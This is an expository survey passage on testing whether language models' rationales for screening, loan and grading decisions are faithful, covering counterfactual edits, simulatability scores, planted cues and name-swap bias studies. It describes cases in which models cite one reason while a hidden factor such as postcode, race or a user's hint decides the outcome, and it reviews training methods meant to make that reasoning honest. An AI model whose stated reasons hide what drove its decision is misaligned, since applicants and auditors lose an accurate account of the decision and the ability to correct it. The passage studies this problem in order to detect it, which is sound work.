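Recourse validity is an optimistic measure because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) notes that altering the right facts reverses a decision only if someone alters them "properly". Arunkumar tested this by extracting the specific changes that three small models recommended and running the rules on the changed application. With the prompt that asked what to change, rationales had recourse validity in 25 to 34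 percent of cases, but following the advice won approval in only 17 to 21 percent.

The calculation also assumes that a person can change one fact without changing the others. Barocas and colleagues point out that a borrower who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their length of employment, which may count against them. So a borrower who acts on a rationale that covers every ground can still be refused again.

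### Consistent runs can hide a ground

Suppose the family's agency asks a model for ten rationales, and five name the assets while five name the home. By the usual measures, these rationales are inconsistent. If all ten named the assets, they would be consistent, but a family that read them all would still not know about the home. When a refusal has independent grounds, varied rationales can be more informative than consistent ones, if someone reads more than one.

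Pooling runs is a slow way to find grounds that the model rarely mentions. In the résumé case, one rationale in ten cited the missing degree. At that rate, ten runs would have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of never mentioning the degree, and an auditor would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Asking the model for every ground in one run takes less compute.

Pooling different models may not help much either, since models tend to pick the same ground. In a further test, Arunkumar used an invented set of rules for blocking software agents' actions and told the models that the order of the rules did not matter. When two open models each gave a single reason for the same refusal, they gave the same one 60 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 37 to 48 percent by chance. All five open models most often cited the rule against writing to unknown internet domains.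 The models favored striking rules over those that took the fewest facts to state.

Arunkumar's main results average the five answers to each prompt, so they don't show how often one model named different grounds for the same refusal.

### When the model also makes the decision

In all these experiments, a program made the decision and the model only explained it, so the true reasons were known exactly. An employer whose language model both rejects an applicant and writes the rationale does not know the reasons exactly. It would have to find the sufficient ones by changing the résumé and rerunning the model. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no facts takes 1,024 versions of the résumé, each of which needs several runs if the verdict varies. The employer can't rely on the written job requirements instead, because the model may not follow them.

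The simplest counterfactual test also fails for overdetermined decisions. If an auditor adds SQL to the résumé and the model still rejects it, the missing SQL seems to have played no part. Adding only the experience or only the degree gives the same result, so the test suggests that none of the three grounds mattered, even if each was enough for a rejection. Arunkumar notes that measures of whether each factor was necessary give every factor a score of zero in such cases. The auditor can instead start with a résumé that meets all three requirements and remove one at a time. If the model rejects the version that lacks only SQL, then missing SQL is enough for a rejection when the other two requirements are met.

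## Why consistent rationales can still be unfaithful

If a model gives the same rationale for a screening verdict each of the ten times it gets the same prompt, it will probably give that rationale again, but the rationale may still be wrong about what caused the verdict. Repeating the prompt can't show which facts the verdict depends on because the input doesn't change, so testing this requires changing the input, for example by removing one requirement at a time.

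### A screener that decides by postcode

Suppose a model rejects applicants from certain postcodes. One such applicant has eighteen months of experience, and the job asks for three years. The model rejects the applicant in all ten runs and cites too little experience every time. Reasoning stability is 100 percent and the mean Jaccard overlap is 1. An auditor then edits the résumé and runs each version ten times:

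| Résumé | Rejections | Reason cited |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 10 of 10 | Too little experience |
| Four years of experience, same postcode | 10 of 10 | No leadership role |
| Eighteen months of experience, different postcode | 0 of 10 | (shortlisted) |

The original rationale implies that more experience would help, but in the second row it doesn't. That row alone isn't conclusive, because an applicant with two independent grounds for refusal would also be rejected after fixing one. The third row is conclusive because eighteen months of experience was enough with a different postcode.

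The rationale passes every other check. It matches the verdict, it is accurate about the résumé and a recruiter would find it convincing. Consistency and faithfulness are logically independent, so all four combinations can occur:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Decides on experience and cites experience in every run | Decides on postcode and cites experience in every run |
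| Inconsistent | Decides on a different gap from run to run and cites the gap that decided it | Decides on postcode and cites experience, SQL or the degree from run to run |

Rationales can be inconsistent but faithful when a model explains before it decides. For example, the model might focus on SQL in one run and reject the applicant for it, then focus on experience in the next, with each rationale accurately describing its own run.

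If a single factor drove all ten verdicts, a screener that gives three different reasons must misstate the cause in some runs. But if all ten rationales match, they could all be right or all be wrong.

A model can easily give the same false rationale repeatedly. The job advertisement and the résumé make short experience the obvious reason to give for a rejection, and people who write rejections rarely mention postcodes. The most probable rationale is therefore much the same in every run, whatever drove the decision.

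A rationale can also pass a counterfactual test and still be unfaithful. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, point out that a model may behave as its explanation implies but have reached its answer in another way. For example, a model screening résumés might favor older applicants but cite experience. Adding ten years of work history to a résumé also makes the applicant look older, so the decision would change as the rationale implies.

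### Tests of cited and uncited factors

Some tests change a factor that the rationale cites, to see whether it matters as much as the rationale implies. Others change a factor that the rationale leaves out, to see whether it affects the decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) planted cues in prompts and found that models often followed a cue without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) inserted words into inputs and checked whether the explanations reflected them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) put mistakes into a model's written reasoning to see whether its final answer changed.

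### Predicting a model from its rationale

*Simulatability* is how well an observer who has read a rationale can predict the model's answers on changed inputs. The counterfactual-consistency score of Chen and colleagues measures this, but a high score may only mean that the answers were easy to guess, as with a screener that rejects nearly everyone. Newer studies therefore also measure how well the observer predicts without the rationale.

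Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this in five steps:

1. A *reference model* answers a question about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. Software picks a similar case from the same dataset, one that differs in at most two recorded features.
3. A *predictor model* sees the first case, the reference model's answer and the second case, and predicts the reference model's answer to the second case.
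4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation in view.
5. The reference model answers the second case, which shows which predictions were right.

The difference in the predictor's accuracy is the *simulatability gain*. Dividing it by the largest gain that was possible yields the *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

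If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 points and the NSG is 9/30, or 30 percent. An NSG of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative value means they mislead.

The postcode screener would have a very low NSG. Suppose an auditor makes 100 changed copies of the rejected résumé. Forty have enough experience, 20 have a different postcode and 40 have some irrelevant change. Without the rationale, a predictor that always predicts "reject" is right on 80. With the rationale, it predicts that the 40 copies with enough experience will be shortlisted, so it is wrong on those and on the 20 with a different postcode. Its accuracy falls to 40 percent, and the NSG is (0.40 − 0.80) / 0.20 = −2.

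Real explanations did much better. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 reference models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations from every model helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. A reference model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model, even a stronger one, that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of their own decision rules that outsiders lack.

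This is evidence that rationales carry information about what drives verdicts, but even the best explanations left nearly two thirds of the predictors' mistakes uncorrected. Some of those mistakes are probably unavoidable, since each reference model answered each case only once and might have answered differently on another run.

After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong for 5.8 percent of pairs with Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7 percent with GPT-5.2 and 15.1 percent with the smallest Qwen 3 model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the predictors would presumably have been wrong on some of the same pairs without them.

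In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Such cases might suggest that models mainly hide their social biases. To check, Mayne and colleagues computed how much more often explanations misled when a given feature changed:

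RR = P(misleading | feature changed) / P(misleading | feature unchanged)

In a task that asked whether a person earned more than $50,000, this ratio was about 1.4 for education and 1.25 for occupation, but about 1.0 for sex, race and age. The models seem to have misdescribed their use of relevant facts more than they hid their use of sensitive ones.

#### Human readers and weaker predictors

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar two-phase test on yes-or-no trivia questions and included human readers. They explained the answers of older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3) and created follow-up questions in several ways, for instance by replacing a key term with a close relative or changing "all" to "some". Their measure is the plain difference between the phases:

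ΔAcc = Acc_phase 2 − Acc_phase 1

| Predictor | Gain from step-by-step reasoning | Gain from an explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| Stronger model | 0.149 | 0.156 |

The human readers also predicted a "robot's" answers to follow-ups on 50 questions more accurately when they had explanations. The gain depends heavily on the predictor, because a stronger one already guesses well without help. On one type of follow-up, the stronger model was right 62.7 percent of the time without an explanation and the weaker one 40.5 percent, which is below chance for yes-or-no questions. The predictors could also decline to guess, so part of the weaker model's large gain probably came from answering more often.

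A rationale that helps predict a model's answers may also do so by giving information about the task instead of the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, models answered questions about a passage, and a predictor then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised them by only 3 to 4.5. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18.2. About three quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on which model wrote the reasoning. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help predict any competent reader's answers.

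The same could happen in screening. A rationale such as "the résumé shows eighteen months of experience and the job requires three years" helps a predictor because most screeners would reject such a résumé. For an applicant from a favored postcode, it could raise the predictor's accuracy even though the screener never considered experience.

### Asking a model to reverse its own verdict

A *self-generated counterfactual* is an edited input that a model writes to change its own verdict. The test needs no second model to make predictions:

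1. The model gives a verdict on the original text x.
2. The model edits the text as little as possible so that its own verdict would change. The result is x′.
3. The same model gives a verdict on x′.

The usual score is the *flip rate*, the share of N texts on which the verdict changed. If f(x) is the model's verdict on x,

Flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The postcode screener would add three years of experience to the résumé, reject it again and score 0 for that applicant.

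A model can also pass by rewriting everything. If it invented SQL skills, a degree, a long career and a new address, the verdict would flip, but nobody would learn which change mattered. Studies therefore measure how close the edit stays to the original, for example with

Closeness = 1 − editdistance(x, x′) / max(|x|, |x′|)

where the edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

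Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran the test on decisions similar to screening. One dataset has 70 hypothetical decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. In the other, the model decides whether a person described in census data earns more than $50,000. The table shows how often the edited text produced the intended verdict. In the "fresh" columns, the model had only the edited text in step 3. In the "same chat" columns, it also had its first verdict and the request to change it.

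| Model | Loans and similar, fresh | Loans and similar, same chat | Income, fresh | Income, same chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 9% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 73% | 68% | 99% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84% | 90% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 84% | 66% | 34% | 50% |

The table omits Gemma 2 9B, which rarely produced a usable edit on these tasks. Most of the larger models could usually reverse their own loan decisions. On the income task, Mistral Small's edits worked about half the time when it judged them without the earlier request in its context, and almost always when the request was included. With the request included, the verdict probably depended on it instead of the person's circumstances, so an auditor should always run step 3 as a separate call.

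Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid edits more often than larger ones, but their results table shows the reverse. Across three model families and six datasets, the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and tied in one.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer effect of size. The study tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on movie reviews and on pairs of sentences labeled for whether one implies the other. The flip rate correlated strongly with model size (0.87) and rose 12 percentage points with each doubling. That range covers about six doublings, and a flip rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the trend must flatten out. Mayne and colleagues also found that faithfulness rose with size among the Qwen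 3 models, but they saw no clear trend among the commercial ones. Greater size probably makes models' explanations more faithful only up to a modest level of ability.

#### Prompts that make explanations more convincing

Kalyvas and colleagues also varied how they asked for the edit. In one version, the model first named the key evidence for its verdict and then changed that evidence. This *rationale-guided* prompt produced smaller edits that were more often in the passages human annotators had marked as important. They measured the second property as

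ESMP = TP / (TP + FP)

where TP counts edits inside the marked passages and FP counts edits outside them. By both measures the explanations looked better, but the flip rate generally fell. The model was changing what a person would regard as the evidence, and its own verdict depended partly on something else.

If a company prompts its screener to identify the decisive evidence before explaining a rejection, recruiters will probably like the rationales more, but the company can't tell from their approval whether the rationales have become less faithful. The experiment used small or older models, though, and asked them to edit texts rather than write ordinary rationales.

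### Planted cues

The tests so far start from what a rationale cites, so they can show that it is wrong without revealing what really mattered. A cue test starts from a suspected influence. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint:

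Acknowledgment rate = answers that switched and mention the hint / answers that switched

According to *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, a 2025 blog post on hiring experiments, studies of this kind often find that the influence appears in about 20 to 40 percent of the models' rationales. If it appears only a third of the time, readers will be wrong about the cause in most of the cases where the influence mattered.

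*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) tested models that read images as well as text, and found that even those specialized for reasoning rarely mentioned subtle image cues in their reasoning compared with cues stated in the text. Text-only reasoning models also struggled to mention cues that the prompt did not state openly. Some models reasoned correctly and then abruptly changed their answer, which the study suggests could be a sign that a cue had influenced the answer.

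Most of the influences that worry employers are unstated. Applicants don't write their gender on a résumé, for example, but a first name usually conveys it. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models and found that the correlation between the two was below 0.6. Even a correlation of 0.6 would leave 64 percent of the variation in one unexplained by the other, so a model's reasoning is a poor guide to how biased its answers are.

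Mayne and colleagues object that cue tests will stop being informative as models improve. A model that no longer follows planted hints has no switched answers to examine, yet its explanations may still be unfaithful about other things. Reversed comparison questions have the same problem, since Arcuschin and colleagues flagged almost none of one model's question pairs. The objection applies mainly to crude hints and is weaker for influences that persist after developers have tried to remove them, as in the hiring study behind the blog post.

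### Changing the name on a résumé

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took 111 real information technology résumés and changed only the names, to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, interview rates hardly differed between groups. When the researchers added details such as a company's name, location and public description of its culture, differences of up to 12 percent appeared in some settings. These differences always favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

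The effect also depended on the output format. With a description of the company Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percent when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' justifications for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and GPT-4o, and found none in over 1,000 responses. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes long reasoning before its answer, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percent more often. Changing the name changed its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention the name's effect in any of these cases.

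Some of the 63 changes were probably ordinary variation between runs, so their rationales had no influence from the name to acknowledge. But random variation would not favor the same groups every time, so the names must have affected some of the decisions. The rationales were probably incomplete more often than false. If a candidate is near the cutoff, a weak work history and the name can both contribute, and a rationale that cites only the work history leaves out the factor that changed the decision.

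An experiment inside the models supports the claim that race and gender influenced the verdicts. Karvonen and Marks worked out which direction in a model's internal activations separates one group from the other, using a different, synthetic dataset. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation vector v to a neutral midpoint b along that direction u:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

This reduced the gaps to under 1 percent in most settings and under 2.5 percent in all. It worked even when the résumé signaled race only through membership in a college alumni network, so removing names would not have been enough. The researchers ran this experiment on open models but searched for acknowledgments in commercial ones, so they did not show both parts of the argument on the same model.

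The blog post suggests that the reasoning leaves out so much because a model can decide on a résumé in a single pass through its network, without having to work through the decision in writing. When a task requires many steps, the model has to do more of the work in its written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks draw the same distinction and conclude that in résumé screening, the reasoning may entirely omit the factors that influenced the decision.

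These models are from 2024 and 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran measured only small effects of race in the rankings of newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, though those models usually recognized the tests. Even if the race and gender effects are gone, the result still matters for biases that nobody has worked to remove.

#### Why the two lines of evidence are compatible

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help to predict behavior and that changing race or sex did not make them more misleading. Karvonen and Marks found an influence that no explanation mentioned. These findings are compatible because an explanation can omit an influence and still predict most decisions. If changing the name flips 10 percent of verdicts, a predictor who ignores names still correctly predicts 90 percent of the verdicts on the swapped résumés. Leaving the name out of an explanation therefore hardly lowers its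 simulatability score, even though an employment lawyer would look for exactly that omission. The tasks also differed in that Mayne and colleagues' descriptions stated race and sex openly, and models more readily mention what the prompt has stated.

### Labels that sway a judge

Language models that grade texts can be tested in the same way, with a label as the cue. Tapwal and colleagues mostly used pairs of summaries that one model had written with the same content but different wording. A good judge should call these a tie, but five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters almost never did when given an ordinary prompt and no labels.

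The researchers then labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program, but swapped the labels. After each verdict, they told the judge the true labels. The judges changed their verdict in 76 to 85 percent of cases, although the texts were the same. The rate fell to between 5 and 22 percent under Proof-Before-Preference, the protocol that locks a judge's notes before it scores.

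The revised verdicts are stronger evidence than the reported change in the explanations. For pairs with unchanged verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues report an average shift of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical. By their own formula, a shift of 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5, so two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts would point in broadly opposite directions. Bolla and colleagues found far higher similarities between repeated runs on medical questions, and Tapwal and colleagues' other experiments produced shifts of only 0.08 to 0.28. The 0.75 figure is therefore hard to accept as it stands.

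One of those other experiments padded a summary with redundant text. With the ordinary prompt, 30 to 55 percent of the judges' explanations favored the padding, for example by presenting it as detail. When judges received a list of criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 48 to 70 percent did. The criteria let judges praise length as if it were a legitimate quality. As with the rationale-guided prompt, more structure made the explanations look more rigorous while an irrelevant cue influenced them more. The study reports no confidence intervals and covers only summaries, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

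### Changes too weak to matter

A counterfactual test can make a faithful rationale look unfaithful if the change to the input is too small. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant with eighteen months of experience and explains that the job requires three years. If an auditor raises the experience to two years and the model rejects the résumé again, the second rejection fits the rationale, because two years is still too little.

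Le and colleagues examined how often researchers make this mistake. They rated changes from 0, for a paraphrase or an edit that doesn't affect the reasoning, to 3, for an edit that clearly shifts support to a different answer. In an argument that mentions bacon, for example, changing "meat" to "vegetable" greatly changes the meaning but may have no bearing on the question. For that reason, embedding similarity hardly correlated with a human annotator's ratings, while ratings by Gemini 3 Flash correlated with them at about 0.89.

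They then had Gemini rate the edits in an earlier study by Tutek and colleagues, and found that more than half scored 0 or 1. For most of the models, fewer than 10 percent scored 3. The objection is serious but limited, because all these edits came from one study and changed a single step of a model's written reasoning rather than the question. They are a poor guide to tests that change a résumé, where the auditor can choose the size of the change.

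The remedy is to report the flip rate separately for each strength s:

FR(s) = edits of strength s that changed the answer / all edits of strength s

A model that behaves as its explanation implies should often change its answer after the strongest edits (a high FR(3)) and rarely change it after edits that should make no difference (a low FR(0)). Le and colleagues subtract one rate from the other. For Llama 3 8B on science questions, the strongest edits to the question changed the answer 84 percent of the time, while equally strong edits to the model's reasoning changed it only 29 percent of the time. But when they edited questions, FR(0) was often above 20 percent for the four small models they tested.

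Weak changes undermine only findings that a verdict stayed the same when it should have changed. The hiring results don't have this problem, because a change that should have made no difference did alter some verdicts.

### Whether the tests suit models that explain themselves

Herrewijnen and colleagues make a broader objection. They argue that tests that edit the input are unsuitable for explanations that models write about themselves. The tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020:

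- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is hard to apply when one model gives different answers to the same prompt.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a model's output, so inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But models can fill gaps from background knowledge. Some predict the sentiment of a review after a researcher has deleted every word that expresses sentiment.

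Edited inputs can also look unnatural and provoke a refusal, and a model may respond to hidden patterns in text that another model wrote.

The first two points are good reasons to distrust a single run on a single edit. An auditor can address both by running each version several times and adding a version that only rewords the résumé. The third point is also right about deletion, and the last section showed that the assumption of separate contributions fails when there are independent grounds for refusal. Testing combinations of changes is slower but avoids this problem. Mayne and colleagues avoid unnatural inputs by taking their second cases from real records. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside because they consider it derived from plausibility and faithfulness, so they don't assess how far their objections apply to it.

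They also concede that if a verdict stays the same when its stated reason is removed, that can be taken as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. Their proposal to judge explanations by whether people can act on them also depends on faithfulness, because they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. For example, an applicant rejected by the postcode screener who then spent two years gaining experience would be rejected again. So someone still has to test whether explanations are faithful, even if the test is imperfect.

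For a screener with unsteady verdicts, the test might look like this. The auditor runs each version of the résumé ten times:

| Version of the résumé | Rejections |
|---|---|
| Reworded, same facts | 9 of 10 |
| Four years of experience | 9 of 10 |
| Different postcode | 1 of 10 |

Using the reworded version as the baseline accounts for both ordinary variation and sensitivity to wording. Against that baseline, experience has no effect and the postcode lowers the rejection rate by 80 points. The auditor could learn from the rationales alone that experience was worth testing. The postcode appears in none of them, so the auditor would have had to pick it out independently from the many résumé details that might matter.

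## Training and decoding methods for steadier rationales

A developer who finds that a screener's rationales vary or mislead can train the model further, or change how it produces and reports its reasons. Training requires a measurable property to reward, and researchers have rewarded explanations that fit the model's other answers, that depend on the same input words as the verdict, or that help an observer predict the model's behavior. None of the four training studies covered here reports how often the trained model gives the same reasons when it explains one decision twice.

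### Explanations that agree across related questions

In 2024, Chen and colleagues used their measure of counterfactual consistency as a goal for finetuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They built the examples in two steps and trained on them in a third:

1. GPT-4 read a question with an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly", and wrote follow-up questions that the explanation could answer.
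2. Claude 2 answered and explained the follow-ups, under instructions to stay consistent with the original explanation.
3. Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, trained on the resulting questions, answers and explanations.

The average consistency score rose from 66.7 to 73.3 out of 100 on the four datasets used in training and from 76.1 to 79.4 on seven new ones. Average accuracy also rose by 2 to 3 points in both groups, though it fell by about 3 to 4 points on three of the seven new datasets. When Llama 2 wrote its own training examples for one dataset, consistency improved by 4.4 percent and accuracy dropped by 5.4 percent.

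The score can rise because the explanation changes or because the model's other answers do. In one example, the model was asked whether one superhero film came out after another, and it gave the same two release years before and after training. Its score still rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its answers to the follow-up questions now matched what those years implied. A screener trained this way might change its decisions to fit its rationales, which would help an employer if those rationales state the right rule. But the method doesn't check whether the original explanation is true. In the paper's own illustration, a model concludes that penguins can fly because all birds can.

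### Explanations that depend on the same words as the answer

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, relied on feature attribution, which scores how much each word of the input contributed to an output. If "SQL" did most to produce a rejection, it should also do most to produce the rationale. They trained two small Llama 3 models on multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answered a question, and software scored each word's contribution to the answer.
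2. The model wrote five explanations of that answer at a temperature of 0.7, and software scored each word's contribution to each explanation.
3. Software ranked the five by how closely their scores matched the answer's scores.
4. Direct Preference Optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, made the model more likely to write the best of the five and less likely to write the worst.

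The match in step 3 is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. Suppose four words matter to a rejection in the order "SQL", "experience", "degree", "hobbies", and the explanation swaps the first two. Then ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the explanation reverses the order, ρ is −1.

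The gains were small. On a set of commonsense questions, the larger model's average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and the correlation for its worst explanation rose from 0.050 to 0.079. The paper correctly reports the second change as a 57 percent improvement, but the percentage is large mostly because the starting value was low. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percent on the datasets used for training. On other datasets it fell by up to 3.6 points, so the paper's claim that the method does not degrade accuracy is too strong.

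As a rough measure of steadiness, the average gap between the best and worst of the five explanations in the same results was 0.263 before training and 0.256 after. Training improved the explanations slightly but did not make them much more alike by this measure.

The reward also depends on the attribution method. Admoni and colleagues used LIME, which measures the effect of hiding parts of the input, and layer integrated gradients, which calculates the model's sensitivity to each word. Training on one method's scores did little to improve the other's. When both methods ranked the same sets of explanations, they picked the same top explanation about 20 percent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 percent. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would agree equally often. This makes the methods' choice of "best" explanation a doubtful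 guide to what drove the answer.

The contrast between good and bad examples also mattered. When the researchers finetuned the larger model only on the best explanations, its average correlation fell from 0.182 to 0.107.

### Reasoning that lets an observer predict the model

Admoni and colleagues compared an explanation with the model's inner workings. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead rewarded simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's answer to a changed input. Their method trains the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, not a rationale written afterwards. It has five steps:

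1. Software makes pairs of questions. Either it adds a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and pairs it with the same question without the cue, or a language model writes a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least".
2. The model reasons about both questions and answers them.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer for the first question and predicts the answer to the other. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
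4. The model rewrites its unfaithful reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. For cued questions, it has to state openly that the cue influenced it.
5. The model trains on faithful and unfaithful examples, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds.

The training minimizes this loss:

L = −R log p(faithful) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(unfaithful) + ε)

The first term falls as faithful reasoning becomes more probable, and the second as unfaithful reasoning becomes less probable. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or hurt the simulator compared with seeing only the answer. The tiny number ε keeps the logarithm finite.

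Before training, the simulator detected 12 percent of the cases in which a cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer to questions about whether one sentence implies another. After training, it detected 87 percent and raised false alarms in fewer than 3 percent of the other cases. On Qwen3-235B, training scored 25 points higher than the best prompt on a measure that combines detections and false alarms. One of the stronger prompts described the test to the model.

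In one example, a woman asked whether she had been wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the user added that they thought she had not. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but justified the same answer by ordinary moral standards, as if the opinion had made no difference. After training, it reasoned that the act was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective, and again answered that she had not been wrong. Hase and Potts try only to make the reasoning report when a model follows a cue, not to stop the model from following it. A hiring model trained this way could still reject applicants by postcode, but a recruiter might learn this from its reasoning.

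That would require the training to cover influences like postcodes, and the results suggest that coverage matters a great deal. The gains extended to new cues that favored an answer but hardly at all to cues against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. On the related questions written by a language model, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one dataset and from 1.5 to 3 on another. On two more datasets, the simulator improved only because the model's answers became easier to guess. Training on cues did not help with the related questions, or vice versa. Task accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 points.

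### Explanations of behavior that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of influences. Karvonen and Marks, who ran the experiment with names on résumés, both worked on this study. The team looked for unexpected behavior in models' replies to real users' prompts. An investigating model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behavior recurred. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

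The researchers used these experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B in two ways. One method taught each model to answer yes or no when asked whether a specific edit would change its behavior. This ability carried over to new investigations, prompts from a different source and planted cues. On the new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations.

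The other taught the model to explain its behavior in its own words and list supporting experiments, which is closer to what a screener's rationale does. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without the explanations. The untrained models' explanations did not help. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate, because they confidently named specific changes that often did not have the claimed effect.

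Training taught Qwen3-8B to mention a user's opinion when explaining its answers to moral questions, but not to tell when the opinion had affected the answer. Before training, it almost never attributed an answer to an opinion the user had stated. Afterwards, it did so in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82 percent of those where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B did better, and its accuracy at attributing answers to cues rose from 59 to 68 percent.

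Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from untrained models help observers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the tasks, since Mayne's cases were decisions based on a few recorded features and theirs were odd behaviors in long, open-ended prompts. They also caution that a good explanation may not address the particular edit a simulator has to judge. Résumé screening falls between the two, with a fixed set of verdicts but long free text, so neither result shows how well trained rationales would work there.

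Training can also change the behavior that the model is supposed to explain. To limit this, the researchers penalized Qwen3-8B for drifting from its original responses to ordinary prompts. The penalty kept its behavior nearly the same but did not improve its predictions about itself.

### Temperature, votes, reason codes and quotations

A company that rents a model may be unable to retrain it this way, but it controls the prompt and what its software does with the replies. Four common options each remove a different kind of variation:

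| Method | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | Random choice of words | Rounding differences, and effects of wording and order |
| Majority vote over several runs | Reasons that few runs cite | Swings in reasons cited by about half the runs |
| Fixed list of reason codes | Different phrasings of one reason | Different choices from the list |
| Required quotations | Evidence that is not in the text | Choices between genuine passages |

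Shergadwala's audit ran the judges at temperature zero, and their justifications still varied widely. Even when temperature zero works perfectly, the model only repeats its most probable rationale. In the ten-run résumé case, that rationale would probably be the missing SQL, and the applicant would never hear about the experience or the degree.

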